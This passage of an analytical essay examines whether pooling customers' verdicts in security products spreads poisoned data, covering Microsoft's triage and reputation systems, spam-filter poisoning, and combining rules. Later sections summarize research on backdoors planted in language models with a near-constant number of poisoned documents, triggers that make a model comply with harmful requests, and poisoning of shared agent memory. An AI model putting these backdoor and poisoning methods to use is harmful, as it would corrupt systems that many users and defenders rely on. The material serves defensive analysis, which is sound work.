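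Microsoft runs a separate copy of each system in each region, so comparing regions is a crude test of whether larger pools do better. For Guided Response, they apparently don't. The smallest region, with 8,900 graded incidents, had an F1 score of 0.87, equal to the average of all 12, while the region with the most alerts scored 0.85. For TITAN, the reputation system, larger pools do seem to do better. The four regions with fewer than 2,500 organizations averaged about 0.85, and the eight with more than 7,500 averaged about 0.92. Freitas and Gharib suggest that smaller regions give the system too little context to spread scores from known items to unknown ones.

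This difference makes sense if verdicts depend mostly on local circumstances and addresses don't. But it is weak evidence, because regions differ in their customers, products and the attacks they face. TITAN scored only 0.87 in the region with the most organizations (18,000), and 0.91 in one with 443. Microsoft also checked TITAN against answers that came partly from the same cross-customer counts that give TITAN its starting scores, so the test partly compares the system with itself.

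TITAN's other figures are closer to what customers care about. After Microsoft deployed it, the product's rate of automatically stopping incidents before they did damage rose by 21%, and it stopped them 1.9 times as fast. Freitas and Gharib also report that customers and Microsoft's own investigators judged 99% of these interventions correct. The paper describes no control group, so other improvements to the product in the same period could account for some of the gain. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and without a published method, outsiders can't check them.

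A newer Microsoft system shows how easily one can credit pooling with the results of something else. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe software that decides which incidents analysts should look at first. It breaks each incident into components, such as the detection rule that fired or the importance of the machine involved, and gives more weight to components that are rare across the region's customers. If *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days and *n* the number that contain a component, its rarity is

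log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))

With a million incidents, a component found in 100 of them gets about four times the weight of one found in 100,000.

Security researchers ranked the incidents of 1,000 customers without seeing the software's ranking. On average, 92.8% of the software's top ten were also in the researchers' top ten, compared with 52.1% when incidents were sorted by severity alone. A standard ranking formula that used the pooled rarities reached 78.6%. Most of the remaining improvement came from adjustments that Microsoft's security researchers made to the weights by hand. A vendor could spread the cost of that expertise over many customers without pooling their data. The pooled rarities may account for much of the formula's 26.5-point gain over sorting by severity, but Freitas and colleagues did not test rarities computed from one customer's own incidents, which might have done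 nearly as well for a large customer.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies counts how many attacks failed at one customer because of what the vendor learned from another customer, or how many false alarms the same sharing caused, and buyers would need to know both.

A vendor could test three versions of a shared model on one customer's later incidents: one trained only on that customer's earlier incidents, one on every customer's, and one on every customer's except that one's. The difference between the first two results would show how much pooling helps that customer, and the third would show what a new customer can expect. The vendor would need to report results by customer size, because an average could hide a large gain for small companies and a loss for large ones with unusual networks.

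Outsiders could begin this work with GUIDE, a public collection of about a million incidents from 6,100 organizations that Microsoft released with the Guided Response paper. It includes customers' verdicts and a code number for each organization. Freitas and colleagues have since added expert priority rankings for 499 of the organizations. GUIDE averages 164 incidents per organization, which is too few to train a good model for most of them, but the larger ones should have enough for a fair comparison.

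Relayed warnings are harder to study. For each attack it blocks, a vendor could record which finding blocked it, which customer that finding came from and when. It could then rerun the case without the finding to see whether the attacked customer's own defenses would have caught the attack. GUIDE can't support this test because Microsoft altered the timestamps in it to protect privacy, and only vendors have the real times needed to tell whether a warning would have arrived before the attack.

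## How one customer's data can mislead the others

Pooling can cause false alarms and missed attacks, which reach customers by the same route as its warnings. Contamination is the spread, intentional or not, of a verdict from one tenant's data to other tenants for whom it is wrong. The verdict may have been right for the original tenant.

Several other failures can look much like contamination to a customer. One is evasion, in which an attacker alters an attack until the detector misses it. The detector doesn't change, so it works as well as before against everything else. Contamination changes the detector, or the list or stored cases it relies on.

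A leak between tenants exposes one company's information to another. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of the risks of letting AI agents write software, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) call such leaks the confidentiality counterpart of contamination. Preventing one does not prevent the other. Microsoft's Guided Response never shows analysts other companies' past incidents, but the model that grades their alerts is trained partly on other companies' verdicts.

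Contamination doesn't require a break-in, as a breach of the vendor does, because the bad data arrives through a channel that the vendor opened to receive customers' data. A faulty vendor update, like the one CrowdStrike shipped in July 2024, can hit every customer at once, but the error starts with the vendor rather than with a customer's data.

### Missed attacks and blocked programs

Contaminated data from one customer can make the system treat a real attack as harmless, or block a legitimate program, for every customer. Email providers ran into both problems early because they let users' reports train a filter that everyone shares.

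In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's own defenses, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam" to make its filter treat their messages as harmless. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 but doesn't say whether any of them worked. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system at the time, so spammers who skewed one component might still have failed to get their mail through.

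Other attackers want the system to penalize something innocent. Bursztein gives an example from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in the Google and Apple app stores.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They trained one filter on everyone's mail, as an organization might. They then added 101 messages full of ordinary words to a training set of 10,000, an increase of about 1%. The filter came to associate those words with spam and held back so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it.

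That 1% is a share of messages, not words. When the researchers raised it to 2%, the added messages contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined, so the experiment doesn't show that 1% of ordinary-sized messages would do the same damage. SpamBayes also relied on a single learning method and had none of Gmail's other checks.

The organization correctly labeled the added messages as spam, but the filter still learned the wrong patterns from them. This matters well beyond spam filtering. Blocking legitimate mail can also let more spam through, since people who lose too much of it switch the filter off and then receive all the spam. Analysts can likewise switch off a detection rule that raises too many false alarms.

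### When the verdict is right

A careless analyst, like an attacker, can contaminate the pooled data, for example by closing 200 alerts as false positives at the end of a shift without reading them. Freitas and Gharib note that analysts don't grade every type of incident, and where few people grade, one careless person has more influence on what the model learns.

Shared errors are hardest to prevent when they start with a verdict that is right for one company and wrong for others, because nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a bank employs penetration testers, who try to break into its network so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Each month they install a remote-control program that criminals also use. The bank's security software correctly raises alerts, and an analyst closes them as benign positives, meaning that the rule recognized the program but the program had permission to be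 there. The identification is valid for every customer, but the permission applies only at the bank. A vendor that stores only the word "benign" records the permission and loses the identification.

Now suppose a criminal installs the same program at a hospital that uses the same vendor. If the vendor keeps a shared reputation list and counts the bank's verdicts as evidence of harmlessness, the program will have a better reputation at the hospital than it should. Microsoft's TITAN does count such verdicts. A shared model may also have learned that this combination of alerts is usually harmless. If the vendor keeps one collection of past cases for all tenants, a triage agent handling the hospital's alert could find the bank's closed incident, read that analysts had judged the program harmless, and close the alert. Asking the bank to check its verdict wouldn't help, because the bank would confirm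 it.

Microsoft's results suggest that benign-positive verdicts do not transfer well between customers. In the region that Freitas and Gharib examined most closely, 81.1% of the triage model's errors (498 of 614) were cases where it either wrongly chose that verdict or missed it. They attribute these errors mainly to customers' inconsistent use of the label.

Four of the six ways to confuse three verdicts involve benign positives, so about two-thirds of errors would have involved them even if every kind of confusion were equally common. More than half of the 498 errors were confusions between benign and false positives, which do little harm because neither verdict means an attack. The worrying errors are the 170 real attacks that the model called benign positives. Errors were counted against the customers' own grades, some of which were presumably wrong. Freitas and Gharib didn't test their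 explanation or trace any error to another tenant's verdict.

More direct evidence comes from outside security. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that keep a shared memory for several users. In the paper's example, one user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the explanation. When a later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent silently applies the stored meaning and gets the answer wrong.

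The researchers ran the same later task with and without the earlier user's request in the shared memory. The earlier request changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset (two of hospital records and one of workplace messages). The researchers wrote earlier requests by hand that could mislead the agent, paired them with related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent otherwise got right. The rates therefore measure how often an agent misapplies a misleading entry already in memory, not how often ordinary use produces one. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

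Newer work suggests that labeling the source of an entry doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), researchers labeled every stored preference with the user it came from and told the agents to put the current user's preferences first. Agents built on several companies' models still sometimes followed another user's preference for hot drinks or business-class flights, or another programmer's naming rules. An agent might therefore apply the bank's verdict at the hospital even when the verdict is labeled as the bank's.

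### The printer files of March 2013

There is no known case of one tenant's verdict misleading the other tenants of a commercial security product. The nearest documented case involves Microsoft's antivirus software, which on March 7, 2013 began blocking a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility, all of them legitimate. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours.

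Batchelder's team concluded that someone had attacked Microsoft's automated systems. A day earlier, an unknown party had submitted hundreds of harmless files doctored to resemble malware. The systems produced detections for them that also matched the genuine software. Batchelder told Reuters that his team found thousands of such files over the following months.

The false data reached Microsoft as file samples, not as customers' verdicts, partly through VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and shares them with security companies. In an October 2013 industry presentation, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Microsoft researchers Batchelder and Jia said they had also checked whether anyone was falsifying telemetry from customers' machines and had found no sign of it. Apart from how the data arrived, the case has every feature of contamination by an attacker, including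 an automated system that spread one outsider's false data to everybody.

Other antivirus companies had similar trouble. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said files from an unknown source had caused it to block legitimate software in 2012. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that AVG had received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, until early 2013. In the same report, two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of sabotaging its rivals this way. Kaspersky denied it, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case.

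The lack of a public case in which one customer's verdict misled the others is weak evidence that this doesn't happen. A vendor would have to notice the error, trace it to one customer and choose to publish it. The customers who received the wrong verdict can't see whose data shaped it. The newest services, which pool more data and act with less supervision, have had the least time to build a public record.

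### What has to go wrong

One tenant's bad data can harm the others only if someone can contribute it and the vendor's system accepts it. The data must then change what the system does for everyone, other tenants or their software must act on the result, and the error must go uncorrected until it does harm. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

Attackers do become contributors when a service is open to the public. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts that were voting "not spam" on spam. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need an account. In October 2024, someone sent forged network traffic that appeared to come from the servers of Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. According to the Tor Project's *Defending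 the Tor network*, the forgeries triggered automated complaints to the companies that host those servers, and the sender apparently hoped to get the servers onto blocklists. The complaints came from real monitoring systems that treated the forged traffic as genuine.

Security products have fewer contributors, most of them paying customers, and there seems to be no published count of how many are fake or compromised. But a company with a harmless local exception, like the bank's, can already contribute data, and most large companies probably have a few such exceptions.

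Microsoft trains its model on customers' grades, and the training steps Freitas and Gharib describe don't include a check of those grades by its own staff. Microsoft also uses the grades as the correct answers when it tests a new model, so a model that repeats a mistake customers make consistently would score higher. CrowdStrike avoids this by having its own analysts label the data. Filtering customers' contributions is hard because, as Jha and colleagues point out, a malicious contribution can look just like a legitimate practice that only a few teams follow.

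In both the SpamBayes experiment and the printer files, bad data changed a shared system's output. Jha and colleagues collect newer demonstrations of this problem, which they call shared-state contamination, on platforms where companies' programmers work with AI agents. Such a platform may keep one searchable index of a company's code, a store of earlier answers to reuse, or a model refined on the suggestions users accept. For each of these, researchers have shown that a legitimate user can influence the answers other people get by planting material those people may never see. These were experiments, not incidents, and most used general text instead of code. It is less clear how far a single customer could shift a security product, since each customer's share of the data shrinks as others join.

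The most striking evidence suggests that security companies act on one another's false verdicts. Kaspersky tried to expose companies that copied its work by telling VirusTotal that it regarded ten harmless files as malicious. Reuters reports that within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had declared the files dangerous. Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files, and a week later half of the products did. Both accounts come from companies with a grievance against competitors that copy them.

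Readers who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article defended the imitators. One argued that no company can analyze all of the more than 100,000 new samples that appear each day, so it makes sense to accept a competent rival's findings and spend the time on files that nobody has examined. This is a reasonable argument for collective defense. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had since become less willing to accept a competitor's findings.

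Within one vendor's pool, there is no second company to question a mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes the same weakness in agents that share a memory store, where false entries can spread faster than each agent's own safety checks can contain them because every agent trusts the store. Guided Response leaves the decision to an analyst, which ought to help, but users confirmed its recommendations 89% of the time, and Microsoft doesn't report how often they rejected the wrong ones.

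How quickly anyone corrects the error depends mainly on whether it is a false alarm or a missed attack. When Microsoft's software blocked printers, customers called to complain, and the fix took hours. Tor's operators also noticed the complaints against them at once, but the Tor Project (2024) didn't announce that the source of the forged traffic had been shut down until November 7, 18 days after the complaints began. It reported that only a few servers had gone offline in the meantime. A missed attack prompts no such calls. The hospital in the example would see a closed alert, or none, and might not learn of the mistake until the criminal did something it couldn't overlook.

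Even then, the vendor may struggle to find everything the bad data affected. Jha and colleagues write that coding platforms don't track how each contribution influences their answers, so operators can't easily trace the damage even after they find the source. Expiry dates like TITAN's help clear bad entries from lists, except for items that keep coming back, as the bank's testing program would. Verdicts in Guided Response's training data can last much longer, because each weekly retraining uses between 7 and 180 days of past incidents, depending on the region. At the upper end, a wrong grade from early January would still affect the model's advice in late June.

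## Whether more customers dilute poisoned input

Dilution is the shrinking effect of one tenant's bad data as more tenants contribute. Whether it happens depends on how the vendor combines contributions and on how many tenants have reported on the same file or type of alert. Even a vendor with 10,000 customers may have only one or two reporting on a given file, so its size alone doesn't ensure that one careless or hostile customer will have little effect.

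### Four ways to combine reports

Suppose a vendor's tenants report on a malicious program. Each tenant reports 1 for malicious or 0 for harmless, and honest tenants all report 1. The vendor blocks the program for everyone as long as its score is at least 0.9. An attacker who controls some of the tenants wants the block lifted. For now, assume that every tenant reports.

The vendor could average the reports and give each tenant equal weight. One tenant's influence, meaning how far its report can change the score the others receive, is then 1/*n* for *n* tenants. A single false report lowers the score from 1 to 0.99 among 100 tenants, and to 0.9999 among 10,000. To push the score below 0.9, an attacker must control 11 tenants out of 100, or 1,001 out of 10,000. The vendor's answer is right under this rule, because the number of tenants the attacker must control grows roughly in proportion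 to the customer base.

Many systems count reports instead of tenants, so a customer that sends more of them has more say. If one tenant sends *v* reports and all the others together send *h*, its influence is

*v* / (*v* + *h*)

If each honest tenant sends ten reports about the program, one bad tenant can lift the block by itself with 111 false reports when there are 100 tenants and 11,111 when there are 10,000. Sending the extra reports is hard by hand but easy with a script. The spammers who sent Gmail huge numbers of "not spam" reports evidently thought the effort worthwhile. A vendor can remove most of the problem by limiting how many reports it counts from each tenant, which moves the rule back toward weighting tenants equally.

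Under a majority rule, the system adopts the verdict that most tenants gave. Taking the median of their scores has the same effect. When honest tenants agree, this is the hardest of the four rules to subvert. If ties count as malicious, an attacker needs 51 tenants out of 100, or 5,001 out of 10,000, to change a malicious verdict to harmless. But honest tenants often disagree, for example about remote-control programs that some companies permit. If 52 of 100 tenants would call such a program malicious and 48 would call it harmless, an attacker who takes over three of the 52 reverses the result.

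A vendor may also act once a fixed number of tenants have reported something, for instance by lifting a block on a program after three tenants call it harmless. An attacker then needs only three tenants whether the vendor has 100 or 10,000, so adding customers does not dilute the poisoned input.

More customers can even make a fixed reporting threshold less reliable when nobody is attacking, because honest mistakes add up. Suppose the vendor blocks a program once three customers report it as malicious, and each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly reporting a particular harmless program. If every customer has the program and they err independently, the chance of three or more wrong reports is about 0.015% with 100 customers and 99.7% with 10,000. A threshold that suits a small vendor can therefore be much too low for a large one.

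The table shows what the attacker needs under each rule to get the malicious program unblocked. The last column does not assume that every tenant reports.

| Rule | 100 tenants report | 10,000 tenants report | 3 tenants report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weight | 11 tenants | 1,001 tenants | 1 tenant |
| Average by volume, ten reports per honest tenant | 1 tenant sending 111 reports | 1 tenant sending 11,111 reports | 1 tenant sending 3 reports |
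| Majority | 51 tenants | 5,001 tenants | 2 tenants |
| Fixed count of three | 3 tenants | 3 tenants | 3 tenants |

### How many tenants have reported on this file

The *n* in these calculations is the number of tenants that have reported on the item, which for most items is far smaller than the number of customers. If only three of a vendor's 10,000 tenants have reported on a program, one false report defeats the average and two defeat the majority. If only one has, its verdict alone determines the average, the majority and the median. Another 10,000 customers would change this only if some of them reported on the same program.

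Security data contains many rare items. Most of the malware files in the Norton antivirus data had appeared on a single machine, so at most one organization could have reported on each of them. Dilution works best for widespread programs, which hundreds of tenants and most other vendors have already judged. An attacker who wants a tool to pass as harmless will choose one that few others have reported on, so the average dilution across all files is a poor guide to how much dilution protects against that attack.

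A vendor could try to get around this by counting silence as a vote for harmless and dividing by all 10,000 tenants. A single false accusation would then raise a program's score by only 0.0001, but so would a correct report from the first victim of a real attack, and the system would ignore it. One customer's detection can protect every customer only if a single tenant's report has a lot of influence, and in that case the other customers can't easily outweigh a bad customer's report. A vendor can't claim both protections for the same file unless it can tell good reports from bad ones by some means other than counting.

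Real systems usually have evidence besides one tenant's verdicts. In Microsoft's TITAN, an address that one tenant has cleared can still be scored as malicious if it keeps appearing alongside known malware. That protection fails if the address starts with a score low enough to stay fixed. Outsiders can't tell whether one tenant's verdicts could lower the starting score that far, because the starting weights are secret.

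### What Microsoft's published figures imply

Copilot Guided Response, Microsoft's pooled triage system, comes closest to the volume rule. Each graded incident counts once in training, so an organization that grades more incidents has more influence. Freitas and Gharib published enough numbers for a rough estimate of that influence. The calculations below use their figures, but they don't report such an estimate themselves.

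In one region, the triage model had about 46,000 graded incidents for training and testing. Microsoft's public GUIDE dataset, from the same region, covers 6,100 organizations, which gives an average of about 7.5 incidents per organization, or 0.016% of the total. This estimate is crude, because GUIDE contains about a million graded incidents and the model used only a small fraction of that number. The paper also notes that some security teams grade far more often than others, so the number per organization varies widely.

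At the other extreme, an organization that by itself filled the quota of 1,000 incidents for one combination of incident type and verdict would supply about 2% of the region's graded incidents, some 130 times the average share. The published training steps include no limit per organization, so they would not stop it from filling the quota for ten combinations, which would be more than a fifth of the total if the total stayed at 46,000.

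Two percent may not harm the model's overall accuracy. But all of those incidents would be of one type, and the organization's verdict could be nearly the only one the model receives for that type.

The quota limits the damage when many other organizations have graded a large number of incidents of the same type as real attacks. Suppose they have graded 900 as attacks in total, and one organization has closed 50,000 as benign. Without the quota, 98% of the examples would be labeled "benign." The quota cuts the 50,000 to 1,000 and the share to 53%, so the model should be less certain that such incidents are benign. If the others had graded only five as attacks, the quota would barely help, because more than 99% of the examples would still be labeled "benign."

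Most types of incident probably look more like the second case. The region's alerts came from about 31,000 detection rules, so there are on average 1.5 graded incidents per rule, or five if we count only the 9,100 rules that appear in GUIDE. The true average is a little higher because some incidents involve several rules, but a few frequently triggered rules must account for a large share of the incidents, leaving thousands of rules with hardly any. Rules with fewer than ten alerts are grouped into a generic category, which keeps a bad verdict on a very rare rule from standing out but spreads it thinly over all the other rare rules. The threshold counts alerts rather than organizations, so one tenant can produce all ten.

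The same paper lists graded incidents for 12 regions, which makes it possible to check whether larger customer bases dilute poisoned input more. The table compares four of those regions, using the number of alerts as a measure of size.

| Region | Alerts in two weeks | Graded incidents | Share of one organization that fills a quota of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most alerts) | 18.4 million | 49,000 | 2.0% |
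| 8 | 2.1 million | 139,000 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 511,000 | 106,000 | 0.9% |
| 12 (fewest alerts) | 25,000 | 8,900 | 11.2% |

The smallest region is by far the most exposed, as the dilution argument predicts, but the pattern doesn't hold across the other regions. Region 1 has 36 times as many alerts as region 10 but fewer than half as many graded incidents, so the same 1,000 incidents carry twice the weight there. Freitas and Gharib explain that regions with more organizations and rules need more memory for processing, which leaves less room for alerts. A vendor that adds customers can therefore end up learning from fewer verdicts if its computers can't handle the extra data.

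The share of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to the harm it can do. In the SpamBayes experiment, poisoning 1% of the training messages was enough to ruin a spam filter, partly because the poisoned messages were so long. Later research on language models found attacks whose success hardly depends on the poisoned share.

### When a fixed number of documents is enough

*UTrace* (2024), a paper on tracing poisoned data in jointly trained models, distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which lower a model's accuracy overall, from targeted attacks, which cause wrong answers on a few inputs chosen beforehand. Dilution is a more natural defense against indiscriminate attacks, because the attacker has to outweigh honest data on every subject at once. A criminal who only wants one tool to go undetected has much less honest data to outweigh.

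A backdoor is similar. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. Researchers had usually described such attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, 0.1% in one case. On that view, big models are safer because they train on so much text that no one could plausibly plant 0.1% of it.

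In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models need more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

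The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured the attack's effect by how much more improbable a model's text became after the trigger. On their scale, an increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text, and with 250 documents the increase was more than 200. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

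The team then varied the share. They continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0.1% to 5% poisoned samples, this time designed to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The model learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned samples in every mixture. It took somewhat more when many poisoned samples arrived in the same small batch of training data, a pattern the researchers don't expect in realistic attacks.

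Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a security company might do. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as analysts' verdicts. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, again with a trigger meant to make it answer in German. In all three, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest. In a second experiment, a trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests, and its success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

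A formula that the researchers fitted to the GPT-3.5 results puts the chance that the trigger works at

(2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*)

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only about five to the number the attacker needs for 80% success. It is a rough fit, since it puts that number at 32 to 37, below the 50 to 90 that the researchers observed, and they warn that small changes to the data can produce a different equation. The developer's settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

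If a shared security model behaved this way, it would resemble the fixed-count rule, except that nobody would have chosen the count. An attacker would need the same few dozen false verdicts at a vendor with 100 customers as at one with 10,000. The vendor's own processing could lower the number of reports required. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pipeline that multiplies reported attacks into training data also multiplies poison.

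### Why security verdicts may be different

The main reason for doubt is that Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text almost never contains, such as three Latin-sounding words in a row. Extra clean documents therefore never showed the model that the trigger was meaningless. This is one possible explanation, and the researchers stress a different one, that larger models learn from fewer examples. In security, however, honest tenants often contradict the attacker. If 300 of them have graded the same type of alert as a real attack, the model learns from their verdicts as well as from the attacker's 50 verdicts of "harmless."

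If no other tenant has graded that type of alert, there are no other verdicts to offset the false ones, and the situation is much like the trigger's. The study's findings are therefore most likely to apply to the rare files and alert types that the simple combining rules also protect least.

The models also differ. A language model with billions of parameters can memorize an odd phrase, but Guided Response compresses each incident so heavily that its random forest may never receive a rare detail. In the published settings, each decision tree also stops splitting a group of incidents when the group falls below a minimum size, which is between five and 15 depending on the version Microsoft selects. Two or three false verdicts can hardly get their own branch, though 50 might.

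An attacker who poses as a customer also has less freedom than someone who writes whole documents, because the vendor's software generates the alerts and the customer chooses one of three grades for each. But the customer controls what happens on its own machines, and so can influence which alerts the software raises.

In the study, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors. After the team fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 50 to 100 examples of correct behavior, the trigger worked much less often, and with 100 or more it worked less than 30% of the time. Such training could help a vendor that knows what to correct. Guided Response's weekly retraining wouldn't help by itself, because the model would relearn the false verdicts until they expired or somebody removed them.

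Finally, Souly and colleagues planted simple behaviors and say that more complex ones might take more data to plant. Treating one kind of alert as harmless is a very simple behavior, so security vendors can take little reassurance from this caveat.

Outsiders could use GUIDE to test much of this without access to Microsoft's systems. They could reverse one organization's grades for a single type of incident, train models on that organization together with 100, then 1,000, then all of the others, and measure how often each model misjudges that type at other organizations. If dilution works, the errors should fall as organizations join. Comparing a type that hundreds of organizations have graded with one that hardly any have would show how far the result depends on the number of reports per type.

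### A guaranteed minimum for attackers

Experiments show what particular attacks did to particular models. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved something more general, about any system that learns from data supplied by several parties. Of *m* parties, an attacker controls *k* and can replace a share *p* of what each of those contributes. Take any bad outcome, such as a finished model that misses one specific attack, and let *u* be the chance of that outcome when everyone is honest. The attacker can then always raise the chance from *u* to

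*u*^(1 − *pk*/*m*)

Since *u* is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result. Suppose the model would miss the attack 1% of the time without poisoning, and the attacker fully controls one party, so *p* and *k* are both 1. With ten parties, the exponent is 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 1.6%. With 100 parties, the exponent is 0.99 and the chance rises only to 1.05%.

| Parties | Attacker controls one | Attacker controls a tenth |
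|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1.05% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.0005% | 1.6% |

The middle column shows that the gain the theorem guarantees to a single bad tenant nearly vanishes as others join. This favors large vendors only if the number of bad tenants doesn't grow in proportion to the customer base. If it does, the gain doesn't shrink, as the right-hand column shows. When bad tenants control half the parties, the chance goes from 1% to 10% at any size.

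The theorem gives only a minimum for what an attacker can achieve. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that attacks designed for one learning method achieve more than theirs, which has to work against every method, including those with built-in defenses. The language-model study shows how large the gap can be. Before poisoning, a model had practically no chance of answering the trigger phrase with gibberish, and the formula guarantees an attacker nothing when *u* is 0. Yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model answer with gibberish reliably. A vendor therefore can't use the 1.05% as evidence that having 100 customers makes it safe.

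The proof describes an attack that uses no false data. Whenever a party the attacker controls is due to contribute, the attacker draws an example that the party could honestly have supplied and simulates how the rest of the training might go. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker submits the example. Otherwise the attacker discards it and draws another. The harm comes entirely from selecting among genuine, correctly labeled examples. A malicious tenant could likewise shift a shared detection model by reporting only real alerts with correct verdicts and leaving out alerts that don't help the attack. A vendor that checks each verdict for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

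To run this simulation, however, the attacker needs examples that resemble the other parties' data and knowledge of how the shared model is developing. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where researchers judge a cipher by how well it withstands an opponent who has every advantage that might leak. They add that an attacker could learn about the other parties' data over time. A tenant of a security service sees the shared model's verdicts on the tenant's own alerts, which is much less information than the proof assumes, so a real attacker using this method might fall short of the guaranteed minimum.

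The theorem also covers federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send the central system only the changes that data would make to the shared model. Security vendors might find this attractive, since customers' telemetry would never leave their own networks. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat federated learning as a special case, in which a participant under the attacker's control sends a doctored update instead of doctored data, and the same formula applies. They cite several earlier demonstrations of poisoning in federated systems, some stronger than their own bound. Honest participants can't prevent the attack by adding random noise to their updates for privacy or by sending them in secret, because the attacker needs to see only how the shared model changes from one round to the next. Secret updates would also make it harder for the vendor to identify which participant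 sent the bad one.

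## Whether more customers give attackers more ways in

As a vendor gains customers, each attacker-controlled customer has less influence on the pool, but there will probably be more of them. An attacker must control at least one customer to poison the pool, and each new customer is another they could try to control.

### How soon one compromised tenant becomes likely

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker takes control of a given tenant within a year. If each of *n* tenants falls or holds out independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold out is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one falls is

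1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 tenants and above 99.9% for 1,000. If *p* is 0.1%, it is 63% for 1,000. Making every tenant ten times safer therefore lets the vendor grow only about tenfold before it faces the same odds.

The 1% is an assumption, but recent figures fall on both sides of it. Coalition, a cyber insurer, received 1.54 claims per 100 policyholders in 2025, of which 0.32 were for ransomware, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). In Britain, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the government's technology department, DSIT, found that 3% of businesses had suffered a cybercrime other than phishing in the previous 12 months. The survey may undercount because some victims never notice. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025)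 gives a typical firm a 9.3% yearly chance of a significant incident, but this is deliberately an upper bound, because it counts only organizations already in Cyentia's database of past incidents.

| Yearly rate per tenant | What it measures | At least one among 100 tenants | At least one among 1,000 | Tenants needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumption | 10% | 63% | 693 |
| 0.32% | Coalition's ransomware claims | 27% | 96% | 217 |
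| 1% | Assumption | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 1.54% | All Coalition claims | 79% | over 99.9% | 45 |
| 3% | UK businesses, crimes other than phishing | 95% | over 99.9% | 23 |
| 9.3% | Cyentia's upper bound | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8 |

None of these figures measures exactly how often attackers gain the ability to grade a company's security alerts. Most of Coalition's claims involved hijacked email accounts or fraudulent payments, and an attacker who can read a company's email can't necessarily grade its alerts. If only one claim in ten gave the attacker that ability, the annual rate would be about 0.15%, and a vendor with 1,000 tenants would still have a 79% chance of at least one such break-in a year.

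The risk also depends on how long the shared data stays in use. If a list's entries expire within hours, an attacker can influence it only while inside a tenant. When a model is trained on 180 days of past verdicts, as Microsoft's is in some regions, its training data can include false verdicts from about half a year's break-ins.

### A bigger prize and weaker customers

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but *p* may rise as the vendor grows. Breaking into one small company costs about the same whether its security vendor has 100 customers or 10,000, but a false verdict that reaches every customer is worth more to attackers at the larger vendor. In Coalition's 2025 claims, 14% of ransomware victims paid, and the average payment was $355,000. By that measure, each further successful attack is worth about $50,000 to the criminals.

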